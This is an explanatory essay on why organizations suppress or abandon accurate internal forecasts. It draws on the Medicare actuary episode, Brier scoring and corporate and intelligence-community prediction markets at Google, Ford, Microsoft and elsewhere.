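# Why organizations suppress accurate internal forecasts, and what would protect them at AI developers

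## What does it mean to own a judgment, and when is a forecast suppressed?

Organizations constantly forecast their own affairs. A company estimates when a product will ship, a ministry estimates what a new benefit will cost, and an engineering office estimates how often a part will fail. An AI developer that releases a model is estimating that the harm the model does will stay below some level. The people who do the work usually form their own estimate, which can differ sharply from the one their managers report. Economists, historians of intelligence and accident investigators have described cases in which the staff's estimate was dropped before anyone with the power to act on it had considered it.

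### One project, two forecasts

Suppose a software company has a release due in June. The project's manager has promised the date to the board, marketing has bought advertising timed to it, and finance has counted the revenue. Privately, the six engineers who write the code put the chance of a June release at 20%.

June is the official forecast, the estimate that the organization plans by and reports upward. The manager promised June without giving a probability, but suppose they would say 90% if pressed. Not every announced date is a forecast in this sense. The economist Robin Hanson observed in slides for a 2007 talk, *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint*, that people lowball their own completion dates and that bosses like software managers who do so, because a short date signals ability. If the manager named June only to hurry the team, and the company quietly planned for September,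 September would be the official forecast and the engineers would not dispute it.

The manager owns the judgment. The owner is the person or office that answers for the official forecast and loses standing, budget or control if it turns out wrong. Ownership has little to do with who made the forecast. A planner may have worked out the June date, but the board will question the manager about it. Ownership also does not imply bad faith, since the manager may sincerely believe in June.

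The engineers' 20% is a contrary forecast, an internal estimate that differs from the official one by enough to change the decision. Suppose the advertising is worth buying if the chance of making the June date is above one half. An engineer who estimates that chance at 75% disagrees with the manager, but the company should buy the advertising on either estimate. On the engineers' estimate of 20%, it should cancel the advertising.

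### Suppression and reasoned rejection

Suppression means stopping people from making, recording, passing on or weighing a contrary forecast, for reasons other than its merits. In a reasoned rejection, the decision-maker hears the forecast, weighs it and sets it aside for stated reasons. For example, a manager might reply that the 20% forecast assumes the team will build the payment module itself, but the company signed a contract on Monday to buy one. That rejection is reasonable even if the team still misses the June date.

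Suppression comes in milder and harsher forms, and each has a respectable look-alike.

1. Nobody asks. The weekly meeting covers finished tasks and never the date. Leaving a question alone is reasonable when no answer to it would alter the plan, which is plainly not so here.
2. The estimate softens on its way up. The engineers say 20%, their team lead writes "challenging", and the department head reports "on track, with risks". A supervisor who knows that this team was too gloomy about its last four projects may fairly raise 20% to 35%, provided the original figure and the reason for the change go up together with the new one.
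3. The manager sends the estimate for further study. This is honest if the study could change the number and will end before the company commits its money. A review that reports in July cannot help with a June date.
4. The manager overrules the estimate and gives no reasons. Good reasons may exist, but nobody else can check them, and a year later nobody can tell the episode from a reasoned rejection.
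5. Management closes the system that produced the estimate, such as a staff survey or a betting market. Cost can justify that. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report for the lending company Upstart, imagined 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, each spending one to four hours on a single question. That comes to between $1,000 and $40,000.
6. Someone punishes the forecaster, or threatens to. Dismissal for poor work looks much the same from outside, so an owner who pleads poor work needs evidence of it from before the unwelcome forecast.

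The mild forms of suppression are the hardest to document because they leave little evidence. *Making soft intelligence hard*, an interview study across three hospital sites, found that some knowledge of safety problems circulated in confidence among colleagues and never reached managers. Formal reporting channels sometimes made this worse, because staff knew that a formal concern would require evidence on the institution's terms and have consequences they could not predict. Some therefore kept quiet, which can happen without anyone intending to silence them.

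Writers define suppression differently. According to a summary by the consultancy Excella, the sociologist Ron Westrum used the word only for harming or stopping the messenger. He called isolating the messenger "encapsulation" and playing a message down by putting it in context "public relations". All three count as suppression in the wider sense if the motive has nothing to do with the forecast's merits.

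One well-documented case near the harsh end is from American health policy. In 2003 Congress was debating a prescription drug benefit for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, and members asked Richard Foster, chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare, what it would cost. Foster's superior, Thomas Scully, forbade him to answer without permission. An assistant warned Foster that "the consequences of insubordination are extremely severe". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the episode in a legal opinion. *Department of Health and Human Services Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004) found no indication that Scully had objected to Foster's method or to the validity of his estimates. Scully let Foster do the calculations, and Foster gave similar ones to the White House budget office. Scully only kept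 them from Congress, on what Foster testified was a "political basis". The case differs from the June project in one respect, which is that Scully presumably stood to lose the bill rather than a reputation for estimating.

Scully never carried out the threat. *Statement of Dara Corrigan Acting Principal Deputy Inspector General*, from the health department, found no breach of criminal law and concluded that the agency's administrator had the final say over what information went to Congress. GAO nonetheless held that the department could not lawfully pay Scully's salary once he had imposed the ban. Government lawyers had objected that an administration must be able to control what its staff tell Congress. GAO replied that an agency may choose one spokesman for its policy positions, but that Congress had asked Foster for technical estimates. The distinction is useful outside government too,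 because an owner has a strong claim to decide the organization's position but a much weaker claim to decide what its specialists estimate.

Scully's conduct was suppression even though the forecast he blocked was probably far too high. In a February 2004 letter, the Congressional Budget Office, which prices bills for Congress, compared its own estimate of $395 billion for 2004 to 2013 with the Administration's $534 billion (CBO, 2004). The Administration's figure was in line with the one Foster had not been free to send. The budget office had projected a cost of $88.5 billion for 2012, but the actual cost was $44.2 billion, because drug spending per person grew more slowly than expected and fewer people enrolled (Cook, 2013, *Costs under Medicare's Prescription Drug Benefit*). The lower estimate was therefore about twice the actual cost by 2012, and the higher one was probably further off.

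### What "accurate" can mean

Suppose June passes and the software has not shipped. The delay alone does not confirm the engineers' 20% forecast, even though it makes them look right. An on-time release would also have been consistent with that forecast, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

A single outcome carries some evidence. If the chance of an on-time release is either the engineers' 20% or the manager's 90%, a missed date is eight times as probable on the engineers' figure (80% against 10%), while an on-time release is four and a half times as probable on the manager's. But a miss barely helps distinguish 20% from 10%, and many disagreements inside organizations are about gaps of that size. Accuracy in the full sense is a property of a record of many forecasts, including those nobody remembers because the feared event did not happen.

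One property of such a record is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them occur. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) of the US Weather Bureau grouped 85 rain forecasts by the probability the forecaster had stated. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecaster had some ability to distinguish wet days from dry ones, but was badly overconfident when giving rain a high probability.

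Calibration alone is a low bar. If three of a company's five projects finish on time, a person who said 60% for every one of them is perfectly calibrated and has given no help in telling the good projects from the bad. Brier wanted a single number that would credit both qualities without tempting forecasters to play the system by writing down something other than what they believed. In its modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: zero is the best possible score and 1 the worst. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, and older figures can look twice as bad as newer ones.)

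Here are the engineers and the manager over five releases, the first of them June.

| Release | Engineers | Manager | Outcome | Engineers' squared gap | Manager's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June release | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fifth | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
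| Average | | | | 0.158 | 0.302 |

The engineers scored better overall, although the manager did better on two of the five events. The manager did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. But five events are very few, and a single different outcome would have reversed the ranking. If the June release had shipped on time and everything else had stayed the same, the engineers would have scored 0.278 and the manager 0.142.

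Forecasters get their best expected score under this rule by reporting honestly. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q (Hoessly, 2025, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*). The score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q, and any gap between them adds its square to the expected score. If June's true chance is 20%, an engineer who states 20% has an expected score of 0.16, one who softens it to 50% has 0.25, and the manager's 90% has 0.65. Even the perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.16, not zero. Hoessly warns against reading a high score as proof of bad forecasting, or a low one as proof of calibration. He also warns against comparing scores from different sets of events, because some events are harder to predict.

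Squaring the error also means the score barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. Suppose a component fails once in a hundred flights. An engineer who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and a manager who calls failure impossible has one of 0.0100. No realistic track record would be long enough to show which of them was the better forecaster, though the difference between their estimates could decide whether anyone should board. For unlikely disasters, a forecaster's scores are a poor guide, and people have to judge the reasoning behind the estimate.

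### Markets and polls

Asking engineers one by one invites the softening described above. Two methods for collecting forecasts from many people try to get round it.

In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the software ships by June 30. It is worth 20 cents to an employee who believes the chance is 20%. If it is selling at 60 cents, that employee expects to profit by selling, and such sales push the price down until buyers and sellers balance. A final price of 37 cents can then be read as a 37% chance that the software ships by that date.

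In 2004, the economist Charles Manski asked why the balancing price should be a probability, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered with a model in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006). The model uses a standard assumption about caution with money, logarithmic utility. Under it, a trader with wealth y and belief q, facing price π, buys y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)) contracts, where a negative number means selling. If wealth is unrelated to belief, purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the traders' average belief. Otherwise, the price is their average belief weighted by wealth.

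Traders' budgets can change the decision a company makes from an internal market. If the six engineers at 20% trade against the manager and one ally at 90%, all with equal budgets, the price settles at 37.5 cents and the company cancels the advertising. If the manager and the ally each have three times an engineer's budget, the price rises to 55 cents and the company keeps the advertising. Over many markets, traders who are often right grow richer and influence the price more, which counteracts this distortion.

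Manski's example assumed traders who are indifferent to risk and bet all their money. Under those assumptions, a price of 33 cents marks the 67th percentile of the traders' beliefs and can be far from the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that when traders are ordinarily cautious and disagree moderately, the price is typically within a percentage point of their average belief. The gap is widest for prices near zero or one dollar, so markets, like Brier scores, work least well for very unlikely events. Company markets also have few traders. *Prediction markets*, a textbook chapter on corporate decisions, explains that some firms therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a quoted price.

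In a prediction poll, participants state probabilities directly instead of trading. An algorithm combines their forecasts, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcome is known. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to markets or polls, forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls, but polls of teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and corrected the combined forecast for miscalibration. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining stated beliefs with market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than prices alone, so the prices did not reflect everything that people knew.

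The choice of forecasting method affects whether an engineer who fears the manager can stay anonymous. A prediction market can hide who sold, though Yagudin and colleagues note that making anonymity credible takes extra work. A poll that weights people by their track records has to link each forecast to the same person's earlier ones, even if only through a code number.

### The two questions

Prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries had squared errors as much as 25% lower than those of expert forecasts (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), yet firms have been indifferent to such markets. Hanson explains this indifference in terms of ownership. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he wrote that failure sets off a search for scapegoats, so project managers resist creating records that show respected people doubted the project. Such a record would spoil the excuse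 "No one could have foreseen that," which he described in *Heads In The Sand*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

Other explanations do not depend on the owner feeling threatened. The first theory on Hanson's 2007 list was that the added accuracy is not worth the time it takes. Yagudin and colleagues blamed clumsy software, the difficulty of writing useful questions and social disruption, but they were much more confident that companies drop these markets than about why. So the first question is whether organizations drop contrary forecasts because the forecasts threaten the owner, or because they take too much time or money, change nothing or are simply weak. Hanson proposed working out where the rival theories predict different things and then checking cases. If threat is the cause, organizations should drop contrary forecasts most often where an owner has the most to lose, and keep them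 on equally uncertain questions that no one owns. If time and money are the cause, organizations should first drop the forecasts that take the most of either and matter least, whoever owns the judgment.

The second question is what would ensure that decision-makers consider a contrary forecast. Recording it is not enough, because a forecast that changes no decision has almost no value, however accurate it is. The company could record the engineers' 20% in a database, dated and signed, and still pay for the June advertising. Someone with authority over that money also has to read the forecast before the company pays, and give a reason if they set it aside.

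## Are forecasts from staff more accurate than official ones?

An organization loses little by ignoring its staff's forecasts if they are usually worse than the official ones. In most published comparisons from companies, pooled staff forecasts were more accurate than official ones, but the margins were often modest and several of the studies rest on very few forecasts. Staff forecasts were also biased, usually toward optimism about the company's projects.

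### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

The largest study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), analyzed trades from internal markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a conglomerate that refines oil and makes basic materials.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
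| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and vehicle design | 58 hand-picked employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Main subjects | Demand for products, deadlines, quality | Weekly vehicle sales, appeal of new features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
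| Rival forecast | Ranges set by in-house experts | Official sales forecast | Ranges and thresholds set by in-house experts |
| Market's mean squared error | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8% and 9% lower (two tests) |
| p-value | 0.00004 | 0.104 | 0.002 in both tests |

Only Ford had official forecasts to compare with the market's. Its experts forecast the weekly sales of six vehicle lines 11 days before each week began, and Ford needed such forecasts to plan purchasing and production. The researchers compared each expert forecast with the market's forecast from just before the experts issued theirs. Very few of the traders could see the experts' forecasts.

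Google and Koch had no formal forecasts of the things their employees bet on. The organizers asked an in-house expert to divide the possible outcomes into ranges that seemed equally likely, and the researchers treated the boundaries between those ranges as a forecast. For a bet on the number of Gmail users, the expert was the Gmail product manager. The manager may well have been responsible for the official judgment too, but probably put less work into a betting question than into a plan.

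Squaring the errors makes the differences look larger than they would to a planner. At Ford, a 26% cut in squared error means the typical miss, measured in vehicles, was about 14% smaller. At Koch, the typical miss was only 4% or 5% smaller.

If the market and the experts at Ford were equally accurate, a gap at least this wide would still turn up by luck about one time in ten, which is the p-value. Researchers conventionally want less than one in twenty, so the Ford result alone does not establish that the market was better. It does not show that the two were equal either, since 78 forecasts are too few to rule out a real advantage of this size. Nor does it mean that the market had a 90% chance of being the better forecaster, because that would also depend on how plausible the idea was beforehand. The 78 forecasts also come from only 13 weeks, and one bad week for car sales could upset several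 of that week's six forecasts at once. Luck is a much less likely explanation of the results at Google and Koch, but the rival forecasts there were weaker.

Ford's experts still had information that was missing from the market price. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz used both forecasts to explain actual sales, the best fit gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the experts 0.38, both clearly above zero. Ford would therefore have done better to combine the two forecasts than to replace one with the other. At Google and Koch, the experts' ranges had no positive weight.

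The published version kept most of these figures. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), in the *Review of Economic Studies*, still reported an improvement of as much as 25%, though it anonymized Koch as "Firm X". Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) quotes the published text, which gives the same p-value for Ford. The draft's summary had named an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, but the published summary named it only at Google.

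### Optimism and the people closest to the work

Google's traders overpriced outcomes that were good for the company by 10 percentage points, according to Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*. The error was larger in markets with only two outcomes, such as whether a product would launch on time. There the good outcome traded at 46 cents on average, but the contracts paid only about 20 cents. Google advised its teams to set goals that they would meet 65% of the time. The traders were thus less optimistic than the company's guideline, but still far too optimistic. (The comparison is rough, because the 20 cents is an average over trades, so busy markets count for more.)

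The bias was concentrated in 38 markets on whether projects would finish on schedule, where traders overpriced the good outcome by roughly 24 points. The bias was small and statistically insignificant in markets on demand and product quality, and in markets on outside news, traders underpriced the good outcome. At Koch, where nearly every question concerned events outside the company, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no general optimism. Employees were too optimistic mainly about results they could influence, which include the ship dates that official forecasts predict.

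Ford's employees were poor at predicting what customers would like. The company ran 48 markets on whether a focus group would want a proposed feature, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, at a stated price. When employees were divided on a feature, its contract traded at a middling price, but apparently none of these features won enough support from the focus groups. This may reflect optimism, but betting on success always meant buying a contract, so the researchers could not distinguish optimism from a preference for buying. They also had only 15 days of trading data because Ford then changed the format.

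Google traders' optimism faded over the two and a half years of data. Fitting a straight-line trend, Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated that traders overpriced good outcomes by about 21 points at the start and no longer did so by the end. More experienced traders tended to bet against overpriced contracts. Traders who had lost money were less likely to return the next quarter, which also raised average skill.

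In the draft's data, 10% of trades came from people betting on a project that they or their friends worked on. The researchers identified friends from a survey of social ties. These traders tended to take the optimistic side, and on average they neither gained nor lost reliably. The lean toward optimism was similar in size for team members and their friends, but it was statistically significant only for the friends. Programmers in general bet against the market's biases and earned higher returns.

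This suggests that the people nearest the work don't always make the best forecasts. They know more about the state of the project, but they also want it to succeed and have their reputations tied to it. For the June software release, the best forecast might come from engineers on neighboring teams, who know how such projects usually go and have no stake in this one. The six engineers who gave the June date a 20% chance were unusually pessimistic by Google's standards.

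Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not fully determine whether the optimism was sincere. Employees may have bet on their own deadlines to impress management, which would explain why the bias was strongest in those bets. But the bias disappeared between 2005 and 2007, and that motive presumably did not. New hires, most of them straight from university, were the most optimistic, which fits the idea that people arrive with false hopes and then learn. Good outcomes also traded 3 to 4 points higher just after a 2% rise in Google's share price, and the effect was gone within days, which a passing mood explains better than an attempt to impress management.

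A third possibility is that the pessimists on a project did not bet against it. The trades reflect only what people were willing to bet on, and an insider who expected failure could stay out of the market.

Sitting close together also makes employees' opinions less independent. Cowgill and colleagues matched trades to office locations and found that people who shared an office held the most similar positions. The similarity fell with distance along the same floor, and employees on different floors of a building agreed no more than employees in different cities. Google moved its staff about every 90 days, so the researchers could check that the pattern wasn't due to like-minded people already sitting together. Six engineers in one room who all say 20% may therefore provide much less information than six independent forecasts.

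### Siemens, Hewlett-Packard and Intel

The case closest to the June example comes from Siemens, though it concerns only one software project. An internal market there predicted that the company would definitely miss the project's deadline, although the company's usual planning tools suggested that it could be met. Gerhard Ortner described the case in 1998, and Yagudin and colleagues quote a later summary by Wolfers and Zitzewitz.

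Hewlett-Packard tried prediction markets on 12 questions between 1996 and 1999, nearly all about a product's monthly sales. Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, divided the possible sales figures into eight to ten ranges and created a contract for each. Between 7 and 26 people traded on each question, during lunch and in the evenings for a week. Most came from marketing and finance. The organizers added about five people from the company's research laboratories who knew little about the products, so that traders would have someone to trade with.

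The company had an official forecast for only eight of the 12 questions, and the market came closer in six. If the two methods were equally good, the market would do at least that well about one time in seven. Chen and Plott also found that the market's errors were significantly smaller, but the practical gain was slight. From the figures they list, the official forecasts missed by 22% on average and the market by 20%. In one case actual sales were 2,210 units, and the market forecast of 1,512 was barely better than the official 1,501. The eight comparisons also come from just four weeks of trading, because the organizers ran several markets at once.

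The traders did better at predicting whether sales would be above or below the official forecast. Chen and Plott checked which side the market prices implied was more likely, and actual sales fell on that side all eight times. That would be very unlikely by luck, although in one case the difference was only two units (1,788 sold against 1,786 forecast). Even if the market's own number were no better than the official one, such a signal could help a manager because it suggests which way to revise the plan.

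Hewlett-Packard used the official forecast to set quotas and pay, so it was partly a target, which is easier to beat on accuracy than an honest best guess. But Chen and Plott heard that the official forecasters had sometimes used the market's results, since the market closed before they published their own figure. That would have made the two forecasts more alike and hidden some of the market's advantage.

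Intel's trial was larger. Benjamin Gillen, Charles Plott and Matthew Shum adapted the betting system used at racetracks, in which the winners share the pool of stakes, so that employees' bets produced a probability for each range of future sales. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014) reports that the resulting forecasts were more accurate than Intel's official one 59% of the time. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz, the Intel study covered 46 combinations of product and period. If the 59% refers to those 46, the staff forecast was more accurate in 27 and less accurate in 19. If the two methods were equally good, there would still be about a one in seven chance of the staff doing at least that well. The published version, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), says only that the staff forecasts were "often" more accurate, and that they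 did best over short horizons and for direct sales. A record of 59% would justify using the staff forecast alongside the official one, but not assuming that the staff are right whenever the two disagree.

### Reasons for caution

People with a stake in the method helped write these studies. Cowgill helped create Google's markets, worked there until 2009 and later received financial support and data from the company. Zitzewitz spent part of 2008 at Google as a visiting scientist and had worked summers at Ford two decades earlier. Chen worked for Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, and Plott helped design the systems tested at both Hewlett-Packard and Intel. Cowgill and Zitzewitz disclosed their ties, and nothing suggests that anyone distorted the data. But people who build a forecasting system are more likely to write up a success than a failure, and Yagudin and colleagues think this leads the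 academic literature to overstate the benefits.

Companies also choose what outsiders can study. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015), a post on an economics blog, points out that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study only markets whose owners would share data, and that bad markets probably close before anyone examines them. The survival of better markets cannot fully explain the good results, since Google and Ford eventually closed their markets too. Google also excluded some of its most important questions. It ran no market on advertising revenue, partly because an accurate forecast would have given thousands of employees inside information about the share price.

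The rival forecasts in these trials were weak, and they are also old. Yagudin and colleagues argue that a market today would compete against much stronger forecasts, because companies have better statistical tools than they did during most of these trials. Official forecasts can also improve without betting. *The Folly of Forecasting*, a study of a manufacturer, found that sales forecasts became more accurate and less inflated when the company asked forecasters to break expected demand down by source.

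A more basic problem is that prices in laboratory markets reflect public information much better than private information, according to a review cited by Yagudin and colleagues. An internal market is supposed to bring out private information, such as one engineer's knowledge that a component keeps failing its tests. Ford's weekly sales depend partly on things that many people can observe, so success in forecasting them doesn't guarantee that a market would bring out a secret that only three people know.

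None of these trials tested forecasts of rare disasters either. They covered sales, deadlines and economic figures, where outcomes are known within weeks or months and traders can learn from their mistakes.

### Betting against one's own team

Employees with bad news have a reason to keep it out of the market. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, suggest that staff may hesitate to bet against their team for fear of insulting colleagues or angering management. The remaining bets would be too optimistic, like those at Google. Ordinary anonymity may not reassure staff. Hewlett-Packard's traders appeared under ID numbers, but everyone could follow the activity under each number, and most of the about two dozen participants worked for the same organization.

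Cummings and colleagues looked for a design in which nobody could work out a colleague's forecast from anything they could see. They used a standard from computer science called differential privacy. Under this standard, if one engineer changes their stated chance of an on-time release from 90% to 20% while everyone else's forecast stays the same, no result visible to the others can become much more or less likely. The probability of any such result may change by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so even a colleague who studied the results closely would learn very little about which forecast the engineer gave.

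This is possible when everyone bets once. Each person submits a probability and a stake, and an operator redistributes the stakes so that accurate forecasters gain on average. The operator adds randomness to the payments, which gives everyone plausible deniability, and honest forecasting still brings the highest expected payment. But more privacy weakens the incentive to think hard about a forecast, because each person's payment can depend less on their own forecast.

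The usual company market, whose price moves after every trade, is much harder to make private. Someone who sees the price fall just after a colleague sits down at a computer can guess who made the trade. The operator could hide individual trades by adding random noise to the price, but traders could then profit from the noise at the operator's expense. Cummings and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, an automated market maker cannot both cap its losses and keep a fixed level of privacy. If it caps its losses, the factor e^ε has to grow faster than the number of trades, so the protection soon becomes too weak to be useful.

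A company that mainly wants to hear bad news would therefore do better with a single round of sealed bets than with continuous trading, although it would give up a running forecast. Sealed bets hide a forecast from other participants but not from the operator, so an engineer who fears the project's manager would need someone else to run the system.

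## Why were forecasting systems that worked abandoned?

Most organizations that tried forecasting markets later closed or ignored them, even when the markets had done better than the official forecast. Some managers were hostile, mainly to markets that predicted their projects would be late. More often, nobody with authority wanted the forecasts enough to use them or to keep the system going after its founders left.

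### Microsoft's schedule markets

*Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (2007), a set of slides by Henry Berg of Microsoft's Information Markets Group, lists trials in nine product and finance groups. At least 12 of the markets concerned project schedules, and others covered bug counts, retail sales and hiring.

Berg called the schedule markets "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The highest-priced outcome usually happened, and when it didn't, the actual outcome was usually next to it. But this was the impression of someone who ran the markets, and Berg acknowledged that there was too little data to score them properly and often no official forecast to compare them with. The alternatives were also poor. Berg wrote that existing schedule forecasts were usually inaccurate, and Todd Proebsting, who started Microsoft's first markets, told BusinessWeek (2006) that the company had "no other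 established forecasting mechanism" for product milestones.

The markets were accurate, but no early adopter made them part of its business after the trial. Most groups found them an interesting experiment. Some schedule markets "undermined management", and the groups did not consider those markets productive. In one extreme case, someone closed a market before its scheduled end. Berg did not record who closed it, what it was predicting or what reason they gave.

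Project managers had several complaints. Everyone who traded could see the price, so staff might learn that a project was probably late before management had a plan. Good project managers also saw the schedule as theirs to control and were reluctant to accept one from a market. And they worried that a forecast of delay would be self-fulfilling. If the engineers on the June release saw an on-time finish trading at 20 cents, some might stop working weekends, and the actual chance of finishing on time would fall further. A manager who closed such a market might sincerely be trying to meet the deadline.

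Managers also had little use for the forecasts. Berg wrote that they weren't interested when a project was on time and were too busy when it was late.

Finance and sales groups were more indifferent than hostile, because they already had formal forecasts and saw little need for better ones. In finance, traders often knew nothing beyond the data in the existing forecast. In sales, useful knowledge was spread across many people, but busy salespeople resisted a new technique that did not directly produce sales. This was a problem for Berg's group, because a market might not be repeated if it was controversial and might attract too few traders to work if it was not.

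### Google's two markets

Google's first prediction market, Prophit, began as a side project by a few employees and eventually covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. Google displayed the prices on the home page of its internal website, so any employee could see when colleagues expected the company to miss a goal.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that for six quarters in a row, Google had set a goal of hiring a senior person to lead a new effort and missed it. A senior executive told a company meeting that the betting on this goal had been "extremely harsh", and joked about being outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management had looked into the problem, adjusted its plans for the new team and decided exactly what type of candidate it wanted, and Google met the goal that quarter.

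Six failures were reason enough to look into the problem, so the market may not deserve the credit. The failures also meant that the market's unfavorable price revealed nothing new. Still, the executive, who could have resented the market, praised it with a joke in front of the whole company.

In a Hacker News discussion opened by the user mfro, one commenter pointed out that anyone who had bet on another failed search lost because the executives read the price and acted. If that happens often, informed employees may stop betting that a goal will fail when management can still rescue it, which is when a warning is most useful.

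Google's prediction market Prophit ended in 2011, according to a summary of Dan Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Scott Alexander wrote in his blog column *Mantic Monday* that the founders had left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Yagudin and colleagues also report that Google stopped using prediction markets after their main advocates left. They write that Hewlett-Packard's markets seem to have stopped when its collaboration with academics ended. None of these accounts mentions a manager closing a market to suppress its forecasts.

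In 2020 Schwarz built a second market at Google, called Gleangen. Any employee can propose a question, and a team of moderators rewrites the vague ones. Alexander reported that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions, but the Google staff he spoke to saw no evidence that executives paid much attention. Employees mostly used it to work out when they would have to return to the office. Google has not abandoned Gleangen. In Asterisk (2026), Schwarz still called it the company's current market.

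The systems were abandoned partly because of the choice of questions. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said in an interview quoted by Alexander that the company most wanted forecasts about secrets such as acquisitions, which raised the same insider-trading problem as forecasts of advertising revenue. Schwarz's market included a question on whether Google would add language models to Gmail by spring 2023, but he later concluded that executives would have preferred to know whether Microsoft would add them to Outlook. He also found that forecasts of competitors' progress caused almost none of the trouble with managers that forecasts of Google's own progress did.

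### The US intelligence community

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies launched a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded points instead of money. By the time funding ended in 2020, about 4,300 people had made some 190,000 forecasts. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) cites research showing that these forecasts were more accurate than predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one person interviewed for the paper estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market.

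No office took over the market permanently. Its developers at IARPA, the agencies' research arm, needed another office to run it and include its forecasts in reports. The National Intelligence Council took on the job and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mission of developing new methods.

IARPA also funded a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used prediction polls and produced more accurate forecasts than the classified market. The agencies circulated the team's training materials, but none of the people interviewed knew of any attempt to put the poll results into a finished report.

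To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. The interviewees had worked in government for a median of 12 years, in posts ranging from regional analyst to national security adviser, and all knew about the forecasting programs. The researchers mainly asked how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage and make them permanent. They then sorted the answers under five explanations they had drawn up in advance.

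| Explanation | Share of interviewees | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers cannot see how to act on a probability |
| Perceived efficacy | 48% | Too few people know how accurate the forecasts were |
| Ease of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new system |
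| Transparency | 8% | People distrust a method they do not know |

The shares add up to 180% because one answer could count toward several explanations. An answer counted toward an explanation if even one of the three researchers thought it relevant. The sample was not representative, since the researchers found people through earlier forecasting projects, academic contacts and referrals. The main question was about future programs, so many answers proposed remedies, and the researchers inferred causes from them.

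The 60% figure includes both people who suggested that forecasts threatened officials or the hierarchy and people who said only that no agency had the job of introducing such tools. In the first group, one interviewee thought mid-level officials would be apprehensive because forecasts "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another said the market challenged the hierarchy by giving every analyst's view equal weight regardless of rank. In the second group, one interviewee said that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The study does not give separate figures for the two groups.

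Samotin and colleagues considered policymakers' lack of interest the most fundamental obstacle. They reasoned that if a senior official asked to see the crowd forecast, analysts would have a career reason to include it. Many interviewees wanted such a champion. But some doubted that the forecasts mattered much, and one argued that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. An analyst who had ignored the market said its users had seemed like "people who were bored" and had no actual job.

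Sixty percent of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention the crowd forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it. One supporter said this would stop analysis from getting "politicized and cherry-picked" on its way up the chain of command. Opponents expected analysts to treat the requirement as a formality, or feared that forcing analysts to comply would create resistance and undermine the tool in the long run.

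### The case that forecasts threaten managers

According to Hanson, a manager resists a market because a price of 20 cents, recorded months before a failure, would undermine the excuse that nobody could have foreseen it. His blog post *Fail Faster* argues that the manager's superiors tend not to insist on the market, even though they would benefit from the warning, because they too want to avoid blame for failures on their watch.

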